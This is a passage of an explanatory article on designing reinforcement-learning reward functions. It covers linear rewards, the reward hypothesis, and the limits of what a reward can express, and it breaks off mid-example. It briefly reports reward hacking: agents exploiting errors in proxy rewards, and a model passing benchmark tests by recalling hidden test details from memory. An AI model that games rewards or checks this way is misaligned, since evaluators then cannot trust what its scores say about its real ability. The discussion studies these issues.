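# Reward functions in reinforcement learning: when an objective can be written as a weighted sum of known features, and how to score outcomes when it cannot

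## What a reward function is, and what linear in known features means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. In the standard setting, the designer specifies the goal only through this number. Someone who wants a robot to deliver parcels well, or a controller to keep traffic moving, must first express that goal as a reward function, which is a rule for assigning rewards.

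Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual definitions of the subject's basic terms. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is and what it carries. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and each action leads to a new state. A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. A trajectory is one complete run from start to end. The reward function assigns a number to each step, usually based only on the current state and action, in which case the reward is called Markov. The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. Because chance can make the same policy produce different trajectories, the value of a policy is its average return.

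Later rewards often count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, which keeps the sum finite when a run never ends and favours reaching a goal sooner. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99^15 = 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts. For short runs with a definite end, one can set γ to 1, which removes the discounting, as the following example does.

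### A delivery robot with two features

Suppose a company scores a delivery robot on how many minutes a trip takes and how many items the robot breaks. Measurable properties like these are called features. The company gives each feature a weight, and a trip's score is the weighted sum of its features.

| Trip | Minutes | Items broken | Return with weights −1 and −20 | Return with weights −1 and −10 |
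|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30 | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Fast | 15 | 1 | −35 | −25 |

The slow trip scores higher when the weight on breakages is −20, and the fast trip scores higher when it is −10. The fast trip saves 15 minutes but breaks one item, so the ranking flips where one breakage counts as much as 15 minutes. Both right-hand columns use the same features, time and breakages, which the company already knew mattered. Only the weights determined whether a robot trained on the score would learn to be careful or to rush.

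Doubling both weights would double every return and leave their order the same. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, as Shi and Knox (2026) put it in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, so a reward with n features leaves n − 1 numbers to find. The robot's designer has one to choose, the number of minutes a broken item is worth, but that can still be hard. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier remark by Littman and colleagues that it is difficult to put a meaningful dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a dropped clean fork. Whatever figure the designer chooses, the result is a proxy reward, which training optimises in place of the true objective. The true objective is what the customers and the company want, whether or not anyone has written it down.

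### Where the phrase comes from

A linear reward is R = w · φ, where φ is the list of features, w is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. If each minute of the robot's trip is one step, φ for that step contains two numbers, 1 for the minute and the number of items broken during it. The features are "known" if someone has already named them and can measure them, so only w is unknown.

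The wording comes from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), which assumes that an expert is maximising a reward "expressible as a linear combination of known features". Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) had already used a linear approximation of the reward for large state spaces. Abbeel and Ng's motivating example was highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the curb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write down a reward for "driving well", because that would require an exact weight for each of these considerations. They reported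 that, in practice, engineers adjusted rewards by hand until the behaviour looked right. They proposed inferring suitable weights from watching someone drive instead.

A footnote in the same paper describes a different difficulty. The true reward for driving may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but hard to express as a function of the states a car can be in. Finding weights doesn't solve this problem, because the missing part is the features. Assuming that the reward is linear in known features means assuming that someone has already found them.

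Researchers still use linear rewards. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) study how to train an agent not to exploit errors in its proxy reward. One version of their method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. For traffic control, the features might be total commute time, vehicle speed, acceleration and the gap between vehicles. The researchers argue that many real tasks roughly fit this form, that people can interpret the resulting weights, and that the restriction keeps the method from guarding against absurd rewards.

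Assuming that a reward is linear in its features does not by itself restrict what the reward can be. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) point out in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that any reward is linear in its features if one of the features is the reward itself. Abbeel and Ng make a similar point with a separate feature for every pair of state and action. Neither list helps a designer much, because the first requires already having the reward and the second needs a weight for every situation the agent could meet. The assumption becomes useful when the list is short and fixed in advance, but then it can be false. When Liu and colleagues scored their policies on features of the true reward that had been absent from training, performance dropped for the version built on the linear assumption but barely dropped for the version without it.

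### Why the linear form is attractive

The main mathematical attraction is an identity that takes four lines to derive. Write V(π) for the value of a policy π, E for the average over the trajectories it produces, and s_t for the state at step t:

V(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t) ]

= E[ Σ γ^t w · φ(s_t) ]

= w · E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ]

= w · µ(π)

The second line substitutes the linear reward. The third moves w outside the sum and the average, which is valid because the weights are the same at every step and on every run. This leaves the average discounted total of each feature, and Abbeel and Ng call the list of these averages the feature expectations, µ(π). Once the weights are fixed, µ(π) determines how good the policy is.

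Suppose the robot's fast policy breaks an item on half of its trips. Its feature expectations are 15 minutes and 0.5 breakages, against 30 minutes and 0 breakages for the slow policy. With weights of −1 per minute and −20 per breakage, the fast policy scores −15 − 10 = −25 and the slow one −30, so the fast policy is better on average even though a fast trip with a breakage is worse than a slow trip. The slow policy is better only if the penalty for a breakage is greater than the penalty for 30 minutes. A designer can compare the policies under any weights without running the robot again, because thousands of logged deliveries reduce to these two averages for each policy.

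Barreto and colleagues extend the identity to the value of taking a particular action first and then following the policy, and they treat each new w as a new task in an unchanged world. In one of their examples, an agent makes and sells goods whose prices change. When prices change, the agent can evaluate its old policies by multiplying stored averages by the new prices. The identity also means that two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good under any weights, which is why Abbeel and Ng could aim to match an expert's performance without recovering the expert's true weights.

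However, the compression loses information about how outcomes vary from trip to trip. A policy that breaks one item on every trip and a policy that breaks ten items on one trip in ten have the same average number of breakages. If their average times also match, every linear reward in these two features scores them equally, even if customers would strongly prefer one over the other.

### Three kinds of adding up

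The derivation sums over features within a step, over steps in time, and over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. People often use "linear" for all three without distinguishing them, but an objective can be additive in any two of these ways and not in the third.

A weighted sum fails when a feature's best value is in the middle of its range. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) gives the example R(φ) = exp(−(φ − a)²), a reward that peaks when the feature equals a and falls away on both sides. If the robot carries soup, a might be the ideal serving temperature. Any nonzero weight on temperature makes hotter soup either always better or always worse. The rewards still add over time and still average sensibly. As long as someone knows about the curve, they can replace temperature with a new feature, closeness to the ideal temperature, and the reward is linear again. Shi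 and Knox credit Ng and Russell with this general approach of keeping the reward linear and putting the curves into the features.

Adding rewards across steps fails when the worth of one step depends on what happened at another. Suppose the robot visits two desks on every round and can leave coffee or tea at each, and the office wants one of each but does not mind who gets which. Let c₁ and t₁ be the rewards for coffee and tea at desk one, and c₂ and t₂ the rewards at desk two. The two good rounds have returns c₁ + t₂ and t₁ + c₂, and the two bad rounds have returns c₁ + c₂ and t₁ + t₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the good rounds cannot both have higher returns than the bad ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward can express some tasks of this type, where the acceptable policies are those that act differently in two states. Adding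 a record of what the robot left at the first desk to the state solves the problem, because the reward at the second desk can then depend on it. Bowling and colleagues (2022) discuss this kind of remedy, and the general conditions under which a reward exists, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

Averaging returns by their probabilities fails when people care about risk. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected value, 5.5, so an agent that maximizes expected return will take it. Many people would choose the reliable 5, just as most would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000. The return correctly ranks 11 above 5 and 5 above 0, so only the averaging conflicts with what people want.

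Economists handle such preferences by passing the payoff through a concave function, one in which each extra unit adds less than the last. With square roots, the sure 5 scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. Applying the square root to each step's reward does not work, because the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots. Skalse and Abate prove that other curves have the same problem. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, the return under one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the return under the other, so it cannot be a curved function of it. They note exceptions for particular environments, where only some trajectories are possible, but a designer would need to know the environment in detail to use them, and the reward would not carry over to a different environment.

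Some objectives fail in more than one of these ways. If the company judges the robot by whichever of its two customers it serves worse, the best next action depends on who has received more so far. Skalse and Abate show that one Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies built from several rewards only when the ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of those rewards, and ranking by the worse-served customer almost never meets that condition.

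### The order of the task

Shi and Knox build a linear reward in steps. The designer first lists the task's objectives and keeps asking why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". The designer then chooses a measure for each remaining objective, such as trip duration in seconds, and drops redundant measures. Finally, the method fits the weights to people's preferences between pairs of trajectories.

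This sequence applies only when a linear reward suits the task. The coffee round and the risky gamble show why a designer should first ask whether any reward function can express the objective. After setting the weights, the designer still has to look for features missing from the list and check the finished reward before training an agent on it. For some tasks, nobody can name the features. People then have to score whole outcomes by comparison, by rubric or with a model as judge, and decide how hard to optimise a score they know to be imperfect.

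## Deciding whether an objective can be written as a reward

People who train AI systems today often start by asking whether a program can check that an attempt at a task succeeded. If it can, the check can serve as the reward, for example 1 when the attempt passes and 0 when it fails. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. A program can check whether an equation was solved correctly or a chess game was won, but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

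### When a program can check success

AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) discusses tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

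Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions by degree.

Most benchmarks lack the last property, because they only pass or fail a solution. Wei points out that averaging over many problems still gives a graded score.

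Preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a hard-to-mark competition problem trivial to mark. Reading code for errors is tedious, but once a programmer has written thorough tests, a computer can check any number of attempts.

As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that virtually all the popular ones of the past ten years have the first four properties. He also remarks that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because few people built benchmarks for tasks that are hard to check, so the record contains few failures on them. His more basic argument, which doesn't depend on that record, is that training needs a very large number of scored attempts, and a check that is fast and uses few resources makes it practical to score that many.

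Software work includes tasks of both types. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and finds that the choice of reward depends largely on whether a reliable checker exists. When a system writes a function or repairs a bug, researchers can compile the code and run tests. An English description of code can't be run, so researchers have rewarded its overlap with a human-written description, which measures shared wording better than shared meaning. For qualities such as readability, they use learned models of people's preferences. One method in the survey adds a score for good reasoning only after the code has passed its tests, so that the system can't make up for broken code with a persuasive explanation. Even good tests usually cover only part of the aim, because a program can pass them and still be insecure, slow or hard to read.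 Tasks with no checker need other methods, such as scoring against a rubric.

### A checker can be wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024 to measure how well AI systems fix real software. Each problem consists of a bug report and the code before the fix, and hidden tests are used to check whether the system's change works. To build the set, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removed those that seemed unfair.

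OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow: they required specific implementation details and so rejected correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description never requested. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

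One problem was to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which appears nowhere in the description. A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail with an import error. Another problem came from a fix for three bugs in a mathematics library. The tests covered all three bugs, although the description covered only one.

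The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems OpenAI selected, so it is weak evidence of the rate in the whole set. Still, about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, had serious flaws after an expert review meant to remove them.

Using such tests as a reward would give some correct fixes a score of 0 and would reward a system for guessing names it had no reason to know. The audit found that memory could help a system guess these names. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some original fixes or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description did not explicitly ask for.

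Better tests would fix these faults, but they wouldn't help with other objectives, for which no assignment of numbers to single steps ranks the outcomes correctly.

### The reward hypothesis and its five conditions

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues worked out when it is true.

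A reward on single steps can reproduce a person's preferences over histories, and over gambles between them, if and only if those preferences satisfy five conditions. A history is a complete record of what the agent observed and did up to some point, and a gamble might be an even chance of one history or another. The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under risk, and the fifth concerns time. The theorem also has a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

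In this theorem, the preferences determine the discount factor, which can vary from step to step. Usually a designer picks one discount factor for the whole task, so fewer objectives can be written as a reward.

The first condition is completeness. For any two histories or gambles, the person must prefer one or be indifferent between them. A person whose values conflict may do neither. Suppose a care home manager wants a robot that notices falls quickly and also respects residents' privacy, but has no view on how much privacy a faster response is worth. This differs from indifference. If the manager were indifferent between two robots, a slight improvement to either would make it the better choice, but if the manager can't compare them, a slight improvement may still leave no preference. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of happiness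 and justice, and of a walk on the beach and breakfast, which may have no common measure. A reward function ranks such pairs anyway, and training uses that ranking even if nobody intended it.

Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Groups can break this condition. Suppose three managers vote on whether a delivery robot should be fast, careful or cheap. From best to worst, the first ranks the options fast, careful, cheap; the second ranks them careful, cheap, fast; and the third ranks them cheap, fast, careful. Fast beats careful, careful beats cheap, and cheap beats fast, each by two votes to one. No reward can match these votes, because it would have to score fast above careful, careful above cheap, and cheap above fast.

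Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B still prefers A when both options carry the same chance of being replaced by a third outcome C. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explains the reasoning with a coin that has already landed but is still hidden. If it shows heads, the person gets C whatever they choose. Their choice matters only if it shows tails, and then they get what they chose, so they should choose A.

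Many people's attitudes to risk break the independence condition. In an example from Maurice Allais, people often prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance too. Milder risk aversion, such as taking a certain $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2 million, need not break independence. It usually conflicts with the fifth condition instead, because a curved value of money, such as its square root, does not add up over steps.

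A limit on an average also violates independence. Suppose a company wants to make as many deliveries as possible while averaging no more than one breakage a day.

| Plan | Deliveries a day | Breakages a day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 0 |
| Even chance of A or C | 15 | 0.5 |
| Even chance of B or C | 20 | 1 |

The company prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. If each has an even chance of being replaced by C, both options stay within the limit and the one containing B delivers more, so the company's preference reverses. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* contains a similar but more abstract example, and shows that such limits can also violate the next condition.

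Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Absolute priorities violate this requirement. Let A be a parcel that arrives on time, B a parcel that arrives late, and C an injured pedestrian. If the company would accept no chance of an injury, however small, to avoid a late parcel, then any gamble with some chance of C is worse than B, and a gamble with no chance of C is better than B, so none is exactly as good as B. A very large penalty for injuries only approximates this preference. If the penalty for an injury equals the penalty for a million minutes of delay, the robot still gains on average by taking a one-in-two-million risk of injury to save one minute.

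The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, is easiest to read as an equation. Write u for how much the person values a history or gamble, and let t be a single step that comes before either A or B:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step t. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. When γ(t) is 1 and the two futures are equally likely, the person doesn't mind which one the extra step delays.

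Goals that depend on the path break this condition. Someone may prefer pasta to curry for dinner, except on days when they had pasta for lunch. Putting "pasta for lunch" before both dinners reverses the preference, which would need a negative γ. A strong dislike of variation has a similar effect. Suppose a worker receives a first payment of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. A worker who wants a steady total will choose 0 after receiving 1, and 1 after receiving 0, so the best second payment depends on the first.

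Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier studied a weaker condition, memorylessness, which only requires that the past never changes which future is better. Together with the first four conditions, it implies that each step has a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. The multiplier can be larger than 1, which makes later rewards count for more. A stronger condition in the same paper, additivity, gives an undiscounted sum of rewards.

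### A proof with two rooms

The same conflict as in the coffee and tea round appears when a robot passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. Its owner is equally happy with two left turns (LL) or two right turns (RR), but finds the mixed routes LR and RL unacceptable. The state contains only the room the robot is in.

Let r₁ be the reward for a turn in the first room and r₂ the reward for a turn in the second. With a discount factor γ, the four returns are:

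V(LL) = r₁(L) + γ r₂(L)

V(RR) = r₁(R) + γ r₂(R)

V(LR) = r₁(L) + γ r₂(R)

V(RL) = r₁(R) + γ r₂(L)

Adding the first two lines uses each of the four rewards once. So does adding the last two. Therefore:

V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

As with the drinks, the two acceptable routes therefore cannot both have higher returns than the two unacceptable ones, whatever the value of γ.

The designer can still get the robot to take one acceptable route, LL, by giving a reward of 1 for every left turn. Without discounting, LL has a return of 2, and a robot trained on this reward will turn left twice. But if an obstacle forces the robot to turn right in the first room, it still earns more by turning left in the second, so it takes the unacceptable route RL.

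The designer can again fix this by putting the first action into the state. The second room becomes two states, "second room after turning left" and "second room after turning right". The designer gives a reward of 1 for repeating the first turn in the second room, and 0 for everything else. Both acceptable routes now have a return of γ, and both unacceptable ones have 0.

This takes very little memory. If the owner wanted the same turn in ten rooms, the state would need only one of three labels: all left so far, all right so far, or mixed. A full record of the nine turns before the last room could take 512 forms. The designer saves memory by working out which facts about the past matter to the goal.

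### Three ways to define a task

Abel and colleagues describe reward as a way for a designer, Alice, to tell an agent, Bob, what she wants. They separate the task Alice has in mind from the reward she uses to convey it, and consider three forms the task might take:

- A set of acceptable policies, as in the two rooms.
- An ordering of policies, which might mark a few as excellent and others as ones to avoid, and leave some pairs unranked.
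- An ordering of trajectories, such as a preference for reaching the goal safely within 30 steps, or failing that an intermediate point within 20.

For each form, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. Whether a reward exists can depend on how strict Alice is. Suppose RR is the only unacceptable route. A reward of 1 for every left turn gives the other three routes returns of 2, 1 and 1, and gives RR a return of 0. If Alice also insists that the three acceptable routes tie, the equation from the proof forces RR to tie with them, so no Markov reward can express the task.

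The researchers also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. List the acceptable policies, and every policy that differs from one of them by a single action.
2. For each policy on the list, calculate how often it visits each state on average, with later visits discounted.
3. Write the value of each policy as a weighted sum of these visits, with the unknown rewards as the weights.
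4. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same value, and every other policy on the list to be worse by at least some margin ε.
5. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards express the task. Otherwise no reward does.

In the two rooms, the policies that differ from LL or RR by a single action are LR and RL. The fourth step requires V(LR) + ε ≤ V(LL) and V(RL) + ε ≤ V(LL). Because V(LL) must equal V(RR), adding the two conditions gives:

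V(LR) + V(RL) + 2ε ≤ V(LL) + V(RR)

The two sums of values are equal, so ε cannot be positive, and the procedure correctly reports that no reward exists.

The procedure runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. It can also search for a single reward that works in several environments. Such a reward may not exist, even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own for the task. A designer who does not know where an agent will operate may therefore be unable to write one reward for all the possible environments.

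To see how common these failures are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets could not be written as a reward. The proportion that could fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

These proportions do not show how often real goals fail, because the sets were random rather than chosen for a purpose. Some failures are also harmless. In one of the paper's examples, one policy ranks above another although they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* excludes such preferences because the two policies produce identical histories. The two-room failure is more serious because the routes do differ, and it breaks the fifth condition.

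The procedure also requires Alice to know the environment and list the policies she would accept, which is rarely possible for a large task. She can still use it on a small model of the task to test a suspected conflict, like the one in the two rooms, before she builds anything.

### Is one number enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replied that the proposal fails if the reward is a scalar (a single number). It argued for vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective.

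"Scalar reward is not enough" quotes the claim in "Reward is enough" that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and objects that weighted sums cannot select every reasonable compromise. Suppose one policy scores 10 on speed and 0 on care, a second scores 0 on speed and 10 on care, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the better of the two extreme policies always scores at least 5, while the balanced policy always scores 4. The balanced policy therefore never wins, even if its owner wants both scores to be tolerable. If the owner cares only about averages, this matters less, because choosing between the extreme policies by coin toss gives an average of 5 on both objectives. If every run has to be tolerable, the coin toss doesn't help, because each run still scores 0 on one objective.

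Vamplew and colleagues also point to absolute priorities, which no single number can represent, and to goals that change. An agent trained only on the total reward can't separate out the part that came from speed, so it has to learn again when speed stops mattering. This is a good reason to record the components separately, but a designer can still combine them into one number for training.

A further argument comes from biology. Vamplew and colleagues observe that animals have separate systems for hunger, thirst and pain, and that pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This is good evidence that many signals feed into an animal's decisions, but weaker evidence that no single ranking could describe those decisions, since the ranking could depend on the animal's current condition.

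*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* clarifies the disagreement between the two sides. Vector rewards can express objectives that a scalar reward can't, but every such objective breaks at least one of the five conditions. The two sides can still disagree about whether such an objective is a mistake to correct or a legitimate goal that needs another form. The answer probably differs between conditions. Circular preferences are hard to defend, but a manager who can't put a price on privacy has not obviously made an error. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan take a middle position, regarding the reward hypothesis as a productive assumption and asking designers to recognise that writing a Markov reward commits them to all five conditions.

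Defenders of scalar reward have a strong reply to the objection about paths. If a goal satisfies the first four conditions, every history h has a value u(h), and a designer can define the reward for the next step t as the change in that value:

r(t, given h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

When these rewards are added over a whole run, the intermediate values cancel and leave the value of the complete history, measured from a starting value of zero. This gives a reward for the two rooms, the dinner and the steady income. It requires memory, because the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it. If each step has only four possible combinations of observation and action, there are about 1.1 trillion different histories of 20 steps. Nobody can specify or learn a separate value for each, so in practice the designer has to find a short summary of the history, such as the direction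 of the first turn.

A language model writing an answer already has much of this memory, because the state normally includes all the text so far. A reward for the finished answer can therefore depend on how its parts fit together. Adding memory doesn't help with incomparable values, circular votes, Allais's choices or absolute priorities, which break the other four conditions.

### Other ways to state an objective

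When a reward on single steps cannot express an objective, designers can choose from several other formalisms. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 of them by which orderings of policies each can express.

A reward machine automates the repair from the two-room example. It adds a small memory with a fixed number of settings, and the reward depends on how the setting changes as well as on the current step. Linear temporal logic builds statements from terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", for example "eventually reach the charger and never enter the kitchen". The objective is the probability that the statement is true of the whole run. Each run either satisfies the statement or doesn't, so this objective can't give partial credit. If neither the environment nor the policies involve chance,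 it can't rank three policies strictly from best to worst.

Long-run average reward suits a process that never ends, such as running a factory. It ignores differences that occur only during a limited period at the start, so a robot could break a hundred plates on its first day without affecting its score. Another approach applies a curve or threshold to a policy's expected return. This can express the goal of succeeding at least half the time, with no credit for doing better. No score assigned to individual trajectories and then averaged can express that goal.

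These four formalisms, and a fifth that adds a term for how random the policy is, can each express some objective that the others can't. Subramani and colleagues found other formalisms that can express more, but suspect that none of the most expressive ones is practical to optimise in general. Some of their results assume very permissive versions of a formalism, such as one with a separate reward function for every possible transition, so the rankings could change for the versions that people can use.

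*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares ways of writing goals by convenience as well as expressiveness. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents. Two ways of writing the same goal can therefore differ in how easily an agent can plan with them or combine them with other goals. Markov rewards are convenient because efficient planning methods exist for them, which helps explain why they remain the standard. Subramani and colleagues proved that average reward and Markov reward can each express orderings the other cannot, although Abel and Ho's table lists average reward as more expressive.

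### Questions to ask of an objective

A designer can put these questions to the people who own the objective before choosing any features:

1. Can a program check success cheaply, and does it accept correct solutions that its author did not think of?
2. Can you compare any two outcomes? If you can't, who has the authority to settle the trade-off?
3. Do several people share the objective, and could their combined choices go round in a circle?
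4. Would you be satisfied with a good average, or do you also need a limit, a guarantee or a steady result? A limit may need its own constraint outside the reward.
5. Is there anything you would not risk at any probability? If so, can you forbid the actions that lead to it instead of setting a penalty?
6. Does the value of a step depend on what happened earlier, and what is the least the state must record to capture that?

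## Choosing features and testing whether they can simply be added up

A designer may know that an objective can be expressed as a reward but still have only a vague goal, such as getting passengers across town well. A reward needs a list of measurable features, and Shi and Knox describe a way to turn such a goal into that list. Since the 1960s, decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several respects, have had a test for whether the features on such a list can be added up.

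### From a wish to measurements

In Shi and Knox's route-planning example, the designer asks why each objective matters, and so replaces "avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" with "minimise cost", "drive safely" with "minimise collisions", and "drive smoothly" with "minimise passenger discomfort". Shi and Knox adapted these questions from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who advised people to work out what they value before they look at the available options.

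The questions matter because rewarding an agent for a means to a goal can make it worse at reaching the goal. For example, a route planner rewarded for avoiding traffic will take a long detour around a jam even when waiting in it would be quicker.

Most fundamental objectives are not directly measurable, so the designer then finds at least one measure for each:

| Fundamental objective | Measure |
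|---|---|
| Minimise time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Minimise cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration, or peak jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) |
| Minimise passenger discomfort | A passenger satisfaction score |

Peak jerk is one of the weaker measures because it is high both in a crash and in an emergency stop that prevents one, so a reward based on it would penalise both.

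Shi and Knox suggest remedies for three common problems. If an objective has no measure, the designer can split it into more concrete parts. If a measure isn't available during training, as when passengers give their ratings weeks later, the designer can use one of its causes instead. If an agent could game a measure, the designer can add others, so that gaming all of them at once would require behaving roughly as intended. The procedure includes no test of whether a set of measures achieves this.

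### Picking a cheap set of measures

The list is now usually longer than it needs to be. Some measures take a lot of effort to collect, and some carry the same information as others. In Shi and Knox's second step, the designer draws an arrow from each measure to the measures it affects, then looks for the set that takes the least effort to collect while covering all the measures that matter. A measure is covered if the designer has chosen it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered.

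Here is an invented graph for the route planner:

| Measure | Cost of measuring it | Causes in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 6 | None |
| Peak jerk | 2 | None |
| Trip duration | 1 | Congestion |
| Trip cost | 3 | Trip duration |
| Passenger satisfaction | 8 | Trip duration, peak jerk |

Suppose the designer wants to cover everything except congestion. Measuring all four features directly costs 14. Measuring congestion and peak jerk also covers all four and costs 8. The best choice is to measure trip duration and peak jerk, which costs 3. Trip duration covers trip cost, and the two together cover passenger satisfaction.

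With five measures, a designer can find this answer by inspection. For larger graphs, Shi and Knox turn the task into a standard problem called minimum cut, which is easiest to picture as plumbing:

1. Draw each measure as a pipe whose capacity is the cost of measuring it.
2. Connect the pipes along the causal arrows, using connections of unlimited capacity.
3. Attach a tap to every measure that has no causes, and a drain to every measure that needs covering.
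4. Find the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity that, when closed, stops all the water. These are the measures to choose.

If water could still get through, some chain of causes would lead to a wanted measure without passing through anything measured. The total capacity of the minimum cut always equals the largest possible flow, so the flow can be used to check the answer. In the example, 1 unit can flow through trip duration and 2 through peak jerk, for a total of 3, so no set with a lower total exists.

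The answer depends on the graph being complete. If tolls also affect trip cost but the designer left them out, the reward contains nothing that reflects them, and the planner will pay any toll to save a second. If the designer adds tolls to the graph with a measuring cost of 1, the method selects them too, and the total rises to 4.

Even if the graph is complete and the features cover a measure, a weighted sum of those features may not reproduce it. For example, a sudden jolt may bother passengers more after an hour in the car than after five minutes. Duration and jerk would then be enough to predict satisfaction, but no weighted sum of the two would predict it correctly.

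The two steps can also conflict. Asking why traffic matters leads the designer to measure time instead, but the selection step would lead back to traffic if traffic cost less to measure. Shi and Knox criticise rewards for intermediate steps because they build in people's assumptions about how to do a task, yet their selection rule is based only on cost and coverage. A designer can avoid the problem by not replacing a measure of an outcome with one of its causes when the agent might find another way to affect that outcome.

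*Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) removes overlap between features by asking what a person values directly. A house buyer may care about total cost, which includes maintenance. Giving maintenance its own weight would count it twice, unless the buyer would also enjoy telling friends how little the house costs to maintain. This method requires no causal graph, and it keeps the outcome on the list of features rather than its causes.

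Shi and Knox also describe a rougher method for designers who don't know all the costs or arrows. It starts with the measures that matter most and replaces expensive ones with their cheaper causes until the set fits a budget. They report no experiments with either method, so it is unknown whether either produces better rewards than an experienced designer's judgement.

### The coin-flip test

Suppose the delivery robot's trips take either 15 or 30 minutes, and it breaks either nothing or one item. Its owner can choose between two coin flips:

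| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched flip | 15 minutes, nothing broken | 30 minutes, one item broken |
| Mixed flip | 15 minutes, one item broken | 30 minutes, nothing broken |

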